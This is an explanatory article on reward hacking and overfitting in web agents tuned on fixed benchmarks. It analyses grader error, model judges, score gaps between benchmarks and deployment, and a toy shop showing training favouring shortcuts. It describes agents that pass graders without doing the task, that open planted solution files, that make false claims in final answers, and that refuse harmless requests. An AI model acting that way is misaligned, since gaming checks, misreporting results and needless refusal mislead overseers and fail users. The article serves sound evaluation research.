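# Reward hacking and overfitting in web agents tuned on a fixed environment

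## How web agents are tuned and scored

A web agent is a language model connected to a web browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding an old order or posting a question to a forum, and the model clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the task finished. Developers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of websites and tasks with an automatic grader. The grader is a program or a second model that decides whether each attempt counts as a success. Developers also use benchmarks to improve their agents, which can then pick up behaviour that scores well on the benchmark but fails on the websites people use.

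The benchmark success rate is the share of benchmark tasks that the grader passes. The deployment success rate is the share of real users' tasks on public websites in which the user gets what they asked for. Comparing the two rates shows how far the first overstates the second, but it takes an extra measurement to find how much of the difference comes from improving the agent on the benchmark.

### What the agent sees and does

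OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the basic loop. The model receives a screenshot of the page and returns actions such as clicks or typing. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out those actions in the browser and sends back a new screenshot. Newer models can also write short scripts that operate the page.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can show a page to a model as a screenshot, as the page's full code in a tree of elements, or as an accessibility tree, a shorter version that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the content. Each entry in the accessibility tree gives an element's role (such as a link or a button), its text and its properties. The software also puts a number in front of each element, so the agent can choose a target from a list. For example, if the "Add to Cart" button has the number 1582, the agent presses it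 by issuing a click on 1582.

The other actions are hovering, typing, pressing key combinations, scrolling, opening and closing tabs, going to an address, and going back. A "stop" action ends the attempt and submits the answer, if the task calls for one. Zhou and colleagues allowed their agents at most 30 steps.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write it as π(a_t | h_t), where a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything the agent has observed up to then. The language model is only part of this policy. The harness can also trim the page before the model reads it (a function f) and translate the model's output into browser commands (a function g), so changing either function changes the policy. Yang and colleagues changed only f and g. They removed actions that models tended to misuse,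 such as hovering and scrolling, cut repetitive text from the pages, and added commands for planning. Without any training, this raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 26.6 percentage points over a similar plain agent.

### WebArena

Most of what follows uses WebArena as its example. For it, Zhou and colleagues built working imitations of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a shop's administration panel, and added a map, an offline Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad. The shop stocks about 90,000 products and the forum has 127,390 posts. The agent starts logged in as a user with a history, such as a customer with more than 35 past orders.

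WebArena runs entirely on the researcher's own machines. Zhou and colleagues chose this setup because live sites show CAPTCHAs (tests meant to stop automated visitors), change their content without warning and alter their settings, which makes comparisons between agents tested months apart unreliable. Each WebArena site comes as a packaged copy of its code and database. The researcher resets a site by replacing the running copy with a fresh one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The same action in the same state then always has the same result. A scripted environment is a fixed set of sites, tasks and graders of this kind.

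The resets are less clean in practice. The technical report on the agent *Surfer 2* (2025) notes that leftovers from earlier runs can affect later tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that the forum limits how often a user may post, so posting tasks are much more likely to fail when run one after another.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, which the WebArena team made from 241 templates. A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "create a ... account identical to my ... one", and the average template yields 3.3 tasks. The graders work in several ways:

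- For some questions the agent's answer must be identical to a reference answer.
- For others it only has to contain certain words. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks of this type against 45 that demand an identical answer.
- Where the wording can vary a lot, a language model compares the answer with the reference. A grader that is itself a language model is a model judge. WebArena used GPT-4 for this in 82 tasks.
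- Where the task is to reach a page or change something on a site, a program inspects the address, the page or the database afterwards.

A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding the telephone number of a shop that does not list one, and the correct response to these is "N/A". The graders check only results, so any route to the right answer or state earns the point. This is fair to agents that find an unexpected route, but a bad route can also earn the point.

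In the 2023 paper, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 67.3% on *WebArena Verified*, a repaired edition whose makers audited all 812 tasks and replaced the word-matching graders. An unofficial leaderboard by Steel.dev lists a system named OpAgent at 71.6% on the original version.

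A score depends on the combination of model, harness, step limit and task set, and scores vary widely between setups. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the newer GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena with a limit of 25 actions. The original grader accepted 51 attempts, or 30.9%. Nearly everything except the model family differs between this test and the one its predecessor took, so the lower score does not show that GPT-5.5 is half as good.

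### Tuning, with and without training

Tuning is any process that selects a policy by its score. Reinforcement learning is the obvious case. It uses the grader's score as the reward and adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. A developer who rewrites a prompt, reruns the benchmark and keeps the higher-scoring version is also tuning.

WebArena's own first results show how a small prompt change can affect the score. The original prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70% overall. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the sentence, the overall score rose to 14.41%, which became the headline result. Success on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but success on impossible tasks fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

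Which prompt is better therefore depends on the share of an agent's requests that are impossible. The published rates imply that about 4% of WebArena's tasks are impossible. If those rates held elsewhere, the two prompts would score equally when about 12% of tasks were impossible, and the discarded prompt would score higher above that. Choosing a prompt by benchmark score favors the one that suits the benchmark's mix of tasks, even when the change, here one general sentence, has nothing to do with any particular website.

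Other changes are tied to particular sites. Gan and colleagues gave their agent short written guides drawn from earlier task procedures. For a question about the shop's best-selling products in January 2023, the guide gives the menu to open (Reports, then Bestsellers), the period to set and the dates to enter, but not the answer. With a limit of 15 actions, the agent's successes rose from 53 to 56 on the 143 tasks that had a guide and stayed at 5 on the 22 tasks without one. These counts reflect human reviewers' corrections of the grader's wrongful rejections. The differences are far too small to rule out chance, but they fit the expectation that directions to one shop's menus help an agent in that shop.

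### Reward hacking and overfitting

Tuning can go wrong in two ways, and people often run them together because both produce a score that is too good.

Reward hacking is behaviour that passes the grader without achieving the task's goal. One WebArena task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York City. The grader checks that the latest post is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". An agent that posted only those four words there would pass without asking the question.

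Overfitting is behaviour that achieves the goal in the environment used for tuning, but by means that fail on other tasks, other sites or later versions of the same site. Suppose an agent can find a best-selling product only by going to Reports and then Bestsellers, because that route worked every time during tuning. The agent returns the right product in WebArena's shop but fails in a shop whose software puts sales figures under another menu.

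Reward hacking and overfitting differ in whether the agent achieved the goal in the tuning environment. A person who checks the forum post will immediately catch the reward hack. Checking the best-seller answer won't reveal the overfitting, because the fault shows only when someone changes the task or the site.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table, a list of tasks with their answers, could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. By these definitions, such a table is an extreme case of overfitting, even though it looks like cheating. If its answers are correct, a user who asks one of the listed questions gets what they wanted, but the table would fail on any question outside the list.

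Testers need a held-out set to detect overfitting, meaning tasks, sites or versions that the developer uses for testing but not for tuning. According to Kapoor and colleagues, WebArena has no held-out tasks and does not model drift, the changes that real websites undergo over time. Its headline score therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned to use online shops in general or only the shop in WebArena.

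### Splitting the gap into three terms

Write B for the benchmark success rate and D for the deployment success rate. Two more rates lie between them:

- T1 is the true success rate on the benchmark tasks: the share in which the agent achieved the goal, whatever the grader decided.
- T2 is the true success rate on unseen tasks on the same sites.

Then

B − D = (B − T1) + (T1 − T2) + (T2 − D).

This equation holds because the middle quantities cancel. It is useful because each bracket needs a different kind of evidence. With invented values of B = 60%, T1 = 54%, T2 = 45% and D = 30%, the 30-point gap between B and D splits into 6 points (B − T1), 9 points (T1 − T2) and 15 points (T2 − D).

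The grader passed the agent on 60 of every 100 benchmark tasks, but the agent completed only 54. The 6-point difference is grading error, which includes both reward hacking and ordinary grader mistakes that the agent did nothing to exploit. People have to review the attempts to measure this error.

The 9 points are the drop in success rate when the tasks are new but the websites stay the same. This drop includes both overfitting to the old tasks and any difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks. Even two tasks from one WebArena template can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, Zhou and colleagues contrast copying a single named code repository with copying every repository that belongs to Facebook. The drop therefore can't be attributed to overfitting alone unless the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. It could also be due to chance. If the two rates came from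 separate sets of 165 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be zero. With 812 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

The 15 points are the loss when an agent moves from the benchmark's websites to the public web. This loss includes the effects of overfitting to one version of a site and of obstacles that Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept out of WebArena, such as CAPTCHAs and shifting content. The mix of tasks also changes. Real users may ask for simpler things than those in benchmarks, which would shrink the loss or even make it negative.

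The first term can also be negative, and it may be for WebArena. It equals the share of attempts that the grader wrongly passed minus the share that it wrongly failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 WebArena attempts that the grader had failed and judged that 5 had completed the task. In the GPT-5.5 run with 51 accepted attempts, the reviewers working with Gan and colleagues found another 12 successes among the rejected attempts, often correct answers in the wrong format. That makes 63 successes, or 38.2%, and a first term of −7.3 points.

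However, the reviewers looked only at failures, so any wrongful passes among the 51 are still in the count, and more than 12 of them would flip the sign. A first term near zero can also result from large errors in both directions that cancel out, so the two kinds of error are worth reporting separately.

### The effect of tuning is the change in the gap

None of this shows that tuning did harm. An agent never tuned on WebArena will also meet CAPTCHAs, unfamiliar layouts and mistaken graders, so it will have a gap too. Only a comparison of the same agent before and after tuning can show how much tuning contributed to the gap.

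Suppose an agent starts with B = 20 and D = 15. Its developers tune it on the benchmark, and it ends with B = 60 and D = 30. The benchmark rate gained 40 points and the deployment rate gained 15, so 25 of the 40 points did not carry over. The gap grew from 5 to 30. Adding invented values for the two middle rates shows where the 25 points went:

| Per cent or percentage points, all invented | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
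|---|---|---|---|
| B, benchmark success rate | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| T1, true success on benchmark tasks | 22 | 54 | +32 |
| T2, true success on unseen tasks, same sites | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| D, deployment success rate | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| B − T1 | −2 | 6 | +8 |
| T1 − T2 | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| T2 − D | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| B − D | 5 | 30 | +25 |

This agent is a better product now that its success rate in deployment has doubled, but a developer who expected 40 more successes per 100 tasks would still be badly disappointed.

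The 8 points in the first term may not all come from reward hacking. Before tuning, the grader wrongly rejected more work than it wrongly passed. An agent that learns to write dates and names exactly as the grader requires will recover those lost points without any false successes, but it will be no more useful outside the benchmark.

Measuring the gap in points can also overstate overfitting. Before tuning, the agent kept three quarters of its benchmark rate in deployment (15 out of 20). If every agent loses a quarter of its successes on the public web, an agent that improved to 60 on the benchmark by general means would reach only 45 in deployment. Its gap would grow from 5 points to 15 without any overfitting, so 10 of the 25 points would come from the higher benchmark rate and only 15 would count against the tuning. Which baseline is right depends on why attempts fail on live sites. Sites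 that block all automated visitors, for example, reduce every agent's successes by the same fraction. A rough check is to see how much of their benchmark rate other agents keep in deployment when they reached a similar rate without tuning on the benchmark.

The comparison also has to keep the base model, the step limit and the untuned parts of the harness the same. Timing is the hardest part to control. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark of 20 self-hosted applications, avoids live pages because they and their data change between runs. If developers test the untuned agent in spring and the tuned one in autumn, the web has changed as well as the agent, so they should run both versions on the same live sites in the same week.

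## Benchmark scores and success on live websites

The best-known evidence of inflated web-agent scores comes from comparing results on two different benchmarks. By early 2025, several companies were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 public websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their new set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people grade every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

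WebVoyager also runs on live websites, so agents there already have to cope with pop-ups, floating ads and changing content. This drop therefore doesn't measure the gap between a benchmark and the real web. It has to come from other differences between the two tests, mainly the tasks, the number of sites, the rules and the graders.

### The claims near 90%

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) chose well-known sites such as Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights, and left out sites that required a login or showed a CAPTCHA. They rewrote some tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and had GPT-4 Turbo write about 100 more from these examples. They corrected the new tasks by hand, then added them to the examples used to generate the rest. A typical task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. Only 22.3% of the tasks have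 answers stable enough to list in full, so somebody has to judge most attempts individually.

He and colleagues judged their own agent's runs by hand and found that it completed 59.1% of the tasks. They also tried GPT-4V as a judge, giving it the task, the agent's final answer and its screenshots. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% of the time when it saw all of them. Scores still depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the agent, the score was 55.5% when GPT-4V judged it and 64.1% when GPT-4o judged itself.

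A year later the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind Operator, reported 87.0% and described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple. The start-up Browser Use claimed 89.1%. According to Zunic's *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, the company removed 55 tasks, moved expired dates forward and ran the agent with GPT-4o. Staff then reviewed the attempts that the model judge had marked "failed" or "unknown" and corrected the verdicts. Zunic describes no such check of the attempts that the judge had passed, so any wrongful passes remained in the score.

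Dropping broken tasks is reasonable, but it changes what the percentage means. The 89.1% score represents about 522 successes on 586 tasks, which would be 81.2% of the original 643. Other developers drop different tasks. Steel's *WebVoyager* leaderboard, for example, lists an agent from the company Kura at 87.0% with 41 tasks removed.

### Harder tasks on more sites

People rather than a language model wrote the first versions of most Online-Mind2Web tasks. Xue and colleagues kept 167 of the crowdsourced tasks in Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic websites. They excluded vague tasks, tasks that websites no longer supported and sites with strong defences against bots. They sorted the 300 tasks by the number of steps a person needed: 83 easy (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (eleven or more). One hard task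 is to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa.

A benchmark is easier to tune for when its tasks come from only a few sites. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so a developer who teaches an agent to use one awkward date picker can improve its results on dozens of tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which has about two tasks per site, the same fix would barely change the score.

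To see how much skill WebVoyager's tasks require, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent. It writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It never uses a menu, filter or form on the website. Human graders found that it completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. It completed 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones, about 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The standard error of the 29-point difference is about 6.5 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

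By this measure, WebVoyager is about as hard as the easy part of Online-Mind2Web. Operator's results are consistent with this. It completed 83.1% of the 83 easy tasks (with a standard error of about 4 points), close to the 87.0% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Harder tasks could therefore explain nearly all of Operator's drop to 61.3% on the full benchmark.

Harder tasks can't explain all of Browser Use's drop from 89.1% to 30.0%, which occurred even though both tests ran it with GPT-4o. The averages that Xue and colleagues give for each difficulty level imply that the four weaker agents completed roughly 55% of the easy tasks. If Browser Use did about that well, some 34 points of its drop came from other causes. The removed tasks and corrected verdicts account for some of this, and the step limit may account for more. Xue and colleagues stopped Browser Use after 25 steps, but in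 the company's own test its average run took 36.2 steps on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking. Xue and colleagues also told all six agents not to use Google Search.

A lenient judge may also explain part of the gap in scores. Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's grading method, with GPT-4o as the judge, to Browser Use's attempts on Online-Mind2Web. The judge agreed with human graders on 71.3% of the attempts, and the humans passed 30.0%. If the judge wrongly passed every attempt they disagreed on, it would have reported a 58.7% success rate, so leniency could have added up to 29 points on these tasks. The most it could have added on WebVoyager is probably smaller, because there were fewer failures to misjudge.

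### How WebJudge grades an attempt

WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time on WebVoyager's own agent. When Xue and colleagues used the judge with GPT-4o on newer agents, agreement averaged 73.9%. They trace much of the decline to false claims in the agents' final answers, which the judge tended to accept as true. Newer agents also make longer attempts, sometimes with more than 100 screenshots, and the judge becomes less accurate as the number of screenshots grows. Good agreement on one agent's attempts is therefore weak evidence that a judge will grade another agent accurately.

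Xue and colleagues designed a replacement called WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score at least 3.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

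WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, matched the human graders' verdicts on 85.7% of attempts, averaged over the six agents. The success rates it produced differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points on average.

These two numbers are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel. WebJudge passed 58.3% of Operator's 300 attempts, while human graders passed 61.3%. The two disagreed on 49 attempts, so WebJudge wrongly passed 20 and wrongly failed 29. With GPT-4o as its underlying model, WebJudge passed 71.8% of the same attempts, wrongly passing about 14% of them and wrongly failing about 4%. The first of the three terms, grading error, is therefore about −3 points for Operator with one model and more than +10 with the other. This comparison isolates grading error because people and WebJudge graded the same attempts.

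Both the human graders and WebJudge graded the agent's actions and screenshots and ignored its closing message. Xue and colleagues left the message out because some agents don't write one and others fill it with invented claims. So an agent that opens the right page and then tells the user the wrong price can still pass.

The drop from 87.0% to 61.3% doesn't isolate any of the three terms. The grader, tasks and sites all changed between the two tests, and the new tasks are harder, so the drop can't be read as overfitting to WebVoyager. It also doesn't measure the third term, the loss between the benchmark's sites and deployment, because researchers selected the tasks for both tests and chose sites that agents could reach. Nobody published results for these agents before and after tuning on WebVoyager, although Zunic recommends the benchmark as a way to "optimize the agent".

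### When a shortcut also serves the user

The search-only agent scored 51% without using the skill that WebVoyager was meant to test, so its method is a shortcut. But it isn't reward hacking, because people checked the answers and the goal was met. A user who asks how long a recipe takes has no reason to care whether the agent found the answer through Google or the recipe site's menus. Overfitting is a poor description too, because searching Google works for questions about thousands of sites. WebVoyager also gives its agent a command for jumping to a search engine and includes Google Search among its 15 sites.

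The score can mislead when it is used to predict success on other tasks. A company that wants an agent to book appointments would learn little from the agent's 51% on questions that Google can answer, and much more from its 3% on hard tasks.

The OSU NLP Group maintains the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard. To keep comparisons between agents fair, the group asks developers to start each task on the specified website, because an agent that starts from Google may end up on a different site where the task is easier. A deployed agent is free to switch sites, so a test that forbids switching can understate how often users get what they want.

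Some of WebJudge's instructions raise the same problem. An agent asked for the "cheapest" item normally has to use the site's sort function, and an agent asked for items under $50 fails if it sets the filter to under $25. The narrower filter hides half the price range from a user who wants to see all of it, but makes no difference to a user who just wants one lamp for less than $50. Tuning an agent against WebJudge would teach it to apply visible filters exactly, and some of the resulting gain in score would be of no use to the user who wants one lamp.

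### The same models on simulated and real sites

In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing simulated and real websites directly. They wrote 532 tedious tasks for WebArena's shop, administration panel, forum and GitLab site, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 forum posts. They also wrote 70 such tasks for real websites and tested three models on both sets.

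| Model | Simulated, 532 tasks (%) | Real, 70 tasks (%) | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 5 to 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 2 to 23 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 5.7 | −2.3 | −8 to 3 |

The intervals use the standard error of a success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-5 on the real sites, p is 0.314 and n is 70, which gives 5.5 points. The simulated rate adds little uncertainty because it is based on 532 tasks, and the standard error of the difference is 6.0 points. GPT-5's drop is therefore probably real, but its size could be anywhere from slight to very large. GPT-4o's apparent gain is based on four successes in 70 attempts and could easily be luck. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because many simulated tasks share a template.

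The two sets also contain different tasks, which adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. If the 70 real chores were harder, the models would have done worse on them even on stable websites.

In the table, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both kept about two thirds of their simulated success rate on the real sites. Blocked pages and similar obstacles could explain this without any overfitting if they removed the same share of every capable agent's successes. Harder tasks could also produce this pattern, and with so few real tasks it may be a coincidence.

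The prompts also gave the agents an advantage on the simulated sites. Miyai and colleagues gave their agents tips about each WebArena site, copied from OpenAI's test of its own agent on WebArena. According to one tip, an order counts as "out of delivery" if the shop marks it "processing". This helps an agent answer questions about WebArena's shop but is useless or misleading in most others. Running the agents without the tips would show how much of the 16.9-point drop the tips explain.

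Grading error is probably the smallest of the three terms here. Only 24 of the 532 simulated tasks use a model judge, and when the team checked three models' answers to those tasks by hand, the judge was right in 70 of 72 cases. The rest of the drop combines the other two terms. Separating them would require testing the agents on new tasks of equal difficulty on the simulated sites, and then on matching tasks on real sites.

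### The argument over live and simulated testing

Miyai and colleagues conclude from this experiment that simulation is the better way to measure progress on chores. Product lists and review counts on real sites change so often that the correct total may change before anyone checks it. Many sites also blocked their agents. The three models ranked in the same order on the real and simulated sites, which suggests that a simulated test can at least rank models correctly.

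The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o was so far behind that almost any test would have put it last, and the difference between the other two on real sites, 22 successes against 17, is well within sampling error. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how often an agent will succeed, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to let it place orders.

Miyai and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think general navigation should be tested on real websites and acknowledge that controlled settings may be more predictable than the real web. Xue and colleagues add that imitating modern sites takes so much work that simulated benchmarks can only ever cover a few of them.

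Live tests leave out much of what makes the web difficult. WebVoyager has no sites with logins or CAPTCHAs, and Online-Mind2Web has none with strong bot protection. Their results are also harder to compare over time. The Online-Mind2Web team promised to replace tasks that stop working, so the 300 tasks in 2026 may differ from the 300 that Operator attempted in 2025.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores for finished work change as the web changes. Its 77 tasks include requests such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking, and the judge checks the agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cites. The same judge scored one set of finished results three times, and the average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agent's work hadn't changed, so the 7.6-point loss came from changes to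 the web. When the researchers ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, the scores showed no systematic decline. A live test can therefore give fairly stable results if the testers grade each attempt promptly.

### Live scores in 2026

Online-Mind2Web scores have risen steeply since 2025, but the highest ones come from the companies that sell the agents. Müller, who runs Browser Use, reports a score of 97% for its agent in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* and lists the scores claimed for its competitors. Princeton University's HAL team reproduced the results on its own leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, where the best score is 42.33%. The team has stopped adding new models, so its results are for models from 2025.

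| Agent on Online-Mind2Web | Score (%) | Who ran or graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97 | Browser Use, with its own judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | OpenAI; judge not published, according to Müller |
| Operator | 61.3 | Human graders working with Xue and colleagues |
| SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.33 | HAL team at Princeton |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 30.0 | Human graders working with Xue and colleagues |

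The harness accounts for some of the spread in scores. On the HAL leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 42.33% with SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and 32.00% with another harness.

Browser Use reached its 97% by tuning without training, and the process is unusually well documented. Müller describes a loop in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changes the harness, runs the evaluation and studies the failures, repeating this for 20 cycles. Several loops run in parallel, and the company keeps the best results. The largest gain came from letting the browser agent write Python to extract data from pages, which should help on any website. Much of the rest came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases.

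Müller himself raises the question of overfitting. He writes that the loop tends to produce fixes for single tasks, and that when he merges its work, he spends most of his time rejecting them. He says that the loop is given only training tasks and that scores also rose on older datasets it was never given. He doesn't give those scores or say which Online-Mind2Web tasks, if any, were in the training set. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on the benchmark at all.

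The judge is a larger concern because Browser Use built the one that guided the loop. Selecting versions by a judge's verdicts favours versions that benefit from its mistakes, and grading the final version with the same judge won't reveal them. Müller has a fair reason for replacing WebJudge, which relies on screenshots and misses data that an agent collects with code. The company has also published its prompts, results and judgments. Independent reviewers could estimate the first term for this agent by grading a random sample of the passed attempts. Until then, the rise from 30.0% to 97% combines better models, a better harness, a different judge and an unknown amount of overfitting.

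Newer live tests give much lower numbers. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 153 tasks on 144 websites, collected from people who use those sites regularly. The tasks involve filling in forms to buy things, book appointments or apply for jobs. A person first completes each task and identifies the final network request, such as the one that places an order. To keep the test safe, the testing software records and blocks that request when the agent reaches it. A model judge then compares the agent's attempt with the person's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the best of eight models, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

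That is far below the 93% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, but the gap doesn't measure overfitting, because the tasks, harness and judge are all different. Zhang and colleagues found that sites often blocked the agents, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the final step. These failures matter to users, but they would also affect an agent that had never been tuned on any benchmark.

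The human check of ClawBench's judge shows how misleading an agreement rate can be. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 attempts, the human reviewer passed 53, and they agreed on 93.46% of all verdicts. For GPT-5.4, they agreed on 84.97%, but the published percentages correspond to 10 passes by the judge, 13 by the human and 23 disagreements. If these figures are correct, the human rejected every attempt that the judge passed, and the two agreed only on failures. Two graders who assigned 10 and 13 passes at random would agree about 86% of the time. Grading error for GPT-5.4 is nevertheless only −2 points.

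The strongest recent models also fall well short of 90% on EverydayBench. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of its 77 tasks (54.55%), with a standard error of nearly 6 points. A model passes a task if its work scores at least 85% overall and no part is seriously deficient. Huang and colleagues repeated any run that timed out or crashed until it finished, so a user who gets only one attempt should expect a somewhat lower pass rate.

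The choice of tasks can change a score substantially even when the agent stays the same. Agent-E with GPT-4o completed 28.0% of Online-Mind2Web in 2025. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that the same combination scored 9% on *WebRetriever* (2026) under one of three scoring protocols. WebRetriever also runs on live sites, with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, and restricts search engines. People verified both results. Agent-E's success rate was about two thirds lower on WebRetriever, with no new tuning that could explain the drop.

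### What happens with real users

Researchers or volunteers working with them chose the tasks in all of these tests. No developer appears to have published the share of real users' tasks that its agent completes, so neither the deployment success rate nor the third term has a measured value for any of these agents. Companies record what users ask for, but a record of an agent's actions doesn't always show whether the user got what they wanted. Users also learn what an agent is bad at and stop asking for it, which would raise the measured rate even if the agent hadn't improved.

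OpenAI's announcement of Operator's model includes a table of eight requests that the company chose itself and ran ten times each. The agent made a shopping list in Todoist all ten times, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. It succeeded four times at formatting text in an online HTML editor, and OpenAI explains that the agent struggles with interfaces it rarely encountered in training.

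Two of the eight requests were for the same task, finding a London concert hall on the booking site Tagvenue. The agent succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the request included exact hours and an instruction to look in the filters section, and in three of ten without those hints. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but people who have never used Tagvenue won't know to mention its filters.

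## Why tuning on a fixed environment favours shortcuts

Tuning keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and on a fixed set of websites a crude rule can score better than the skill the tasks are supposed to require. An invented online shop where the agent has only two strategies shows how this happens.

### A toy shop

An agent receives a request for a product, types it into the shop's search box and has to choose one of the results. On a share q of the training pages, the right product is the first result. The agent has two strategies:

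- Strategy A clicks the first result without reading anything. Its average reward is q.
- Strategy B reads the descriptions and picks the product that matches. Its average reward is 0.9 wherever the product appears, because it misreads one page in ten.

The grader makes no mistakes. It gives a reward of 1 for the right product and 0 for any other.

The agent uses A with probability p and B otherwise. Training adjusts p through a number θ, the log-odds of choosing A, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In the simplest version, an attempt with reward r changes θ by r(1 − p) if the agent used A and by −rp if it used B, multiplied in both cases by a small step size. The agent uses A on a share p of its attempts and earns q on average when it does, so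 the average change in θ is proportional to

p · q(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 0.9p = p(1 − p)(q − 0.9).

The factor p(1 − p) is positive as long as the agent sometimes tries each strategy, so the direction of training depends only on whether q is above 0.9. If it is, training moves the agent towards A until it clicks the first result almost every time, regardless of how well that works in other shops.

Suppose that q is 0.95 in training, that the agent starts with p = 0.5, and that q is only 0.2 on the site where the developer deploys it:

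| Success rate (%) | Training shop | Deployed site |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 95 | 20 |
| Strategy B | 90 | 90 |
| Agent before training (p = 0.5) | 92.5 | 55 |
| Agent after training (p close to 1) | 95 | 20 |

Training raised the agent's performance by 2.5 points on the benchmark but lowered it by 35 points in deployment. This is overfitting rather than reward hacking, because the agent had found the right product every time the grader gave it a reward.

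The factor p(1 − p) also affects how soon the shortcut takes over. If the model almost never clicks blindly, training has few blind clicks to reinforce. With small training steps, an agent that starts with p at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. p stays very low for most of that time, so a training run can look normal for a long time before the agent's behaviour changes quickly.

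The threshold depends on how hard the honest method is. If the descriptions were confusing and B succeeded only 60% of the time, training would favour A whenever q exceeded 0.6.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar effect of difficulty in language models that they did not train. They gave five models text games such as Wordle and a mock file system, where they hid the solution and planted a bug in the game's code. When they made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses, most of the models used the planted shortcuts more often. In a separate test, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again. Two of the five models never opened it in this test, and each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the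 size of the effect is uncertain.

### Selection without gradients

A developer who revises prompts and keeps the best one is solving the same problem as the training algorithm. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write it as

max over H of J(M, H),

where M is the model, H is the harness and J is the average score on the tasks. The developer changes H and leaves M alone, while reinforcement learning changes M. Both raise the same average, and in the toy shop that average rewards clicking the first result.

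Suppose a developer tests two prompts on 100 training pages. "Choose the first result" scores 95 every time, while "Read every description" scores 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the developer runs each prompt once and keeps the higher scorer, the first-result prompt wins about 94% of the time. A single comparison is therefore usually enough to select the shortcut, whereas policy-gradient training needs many small updates to reach it.

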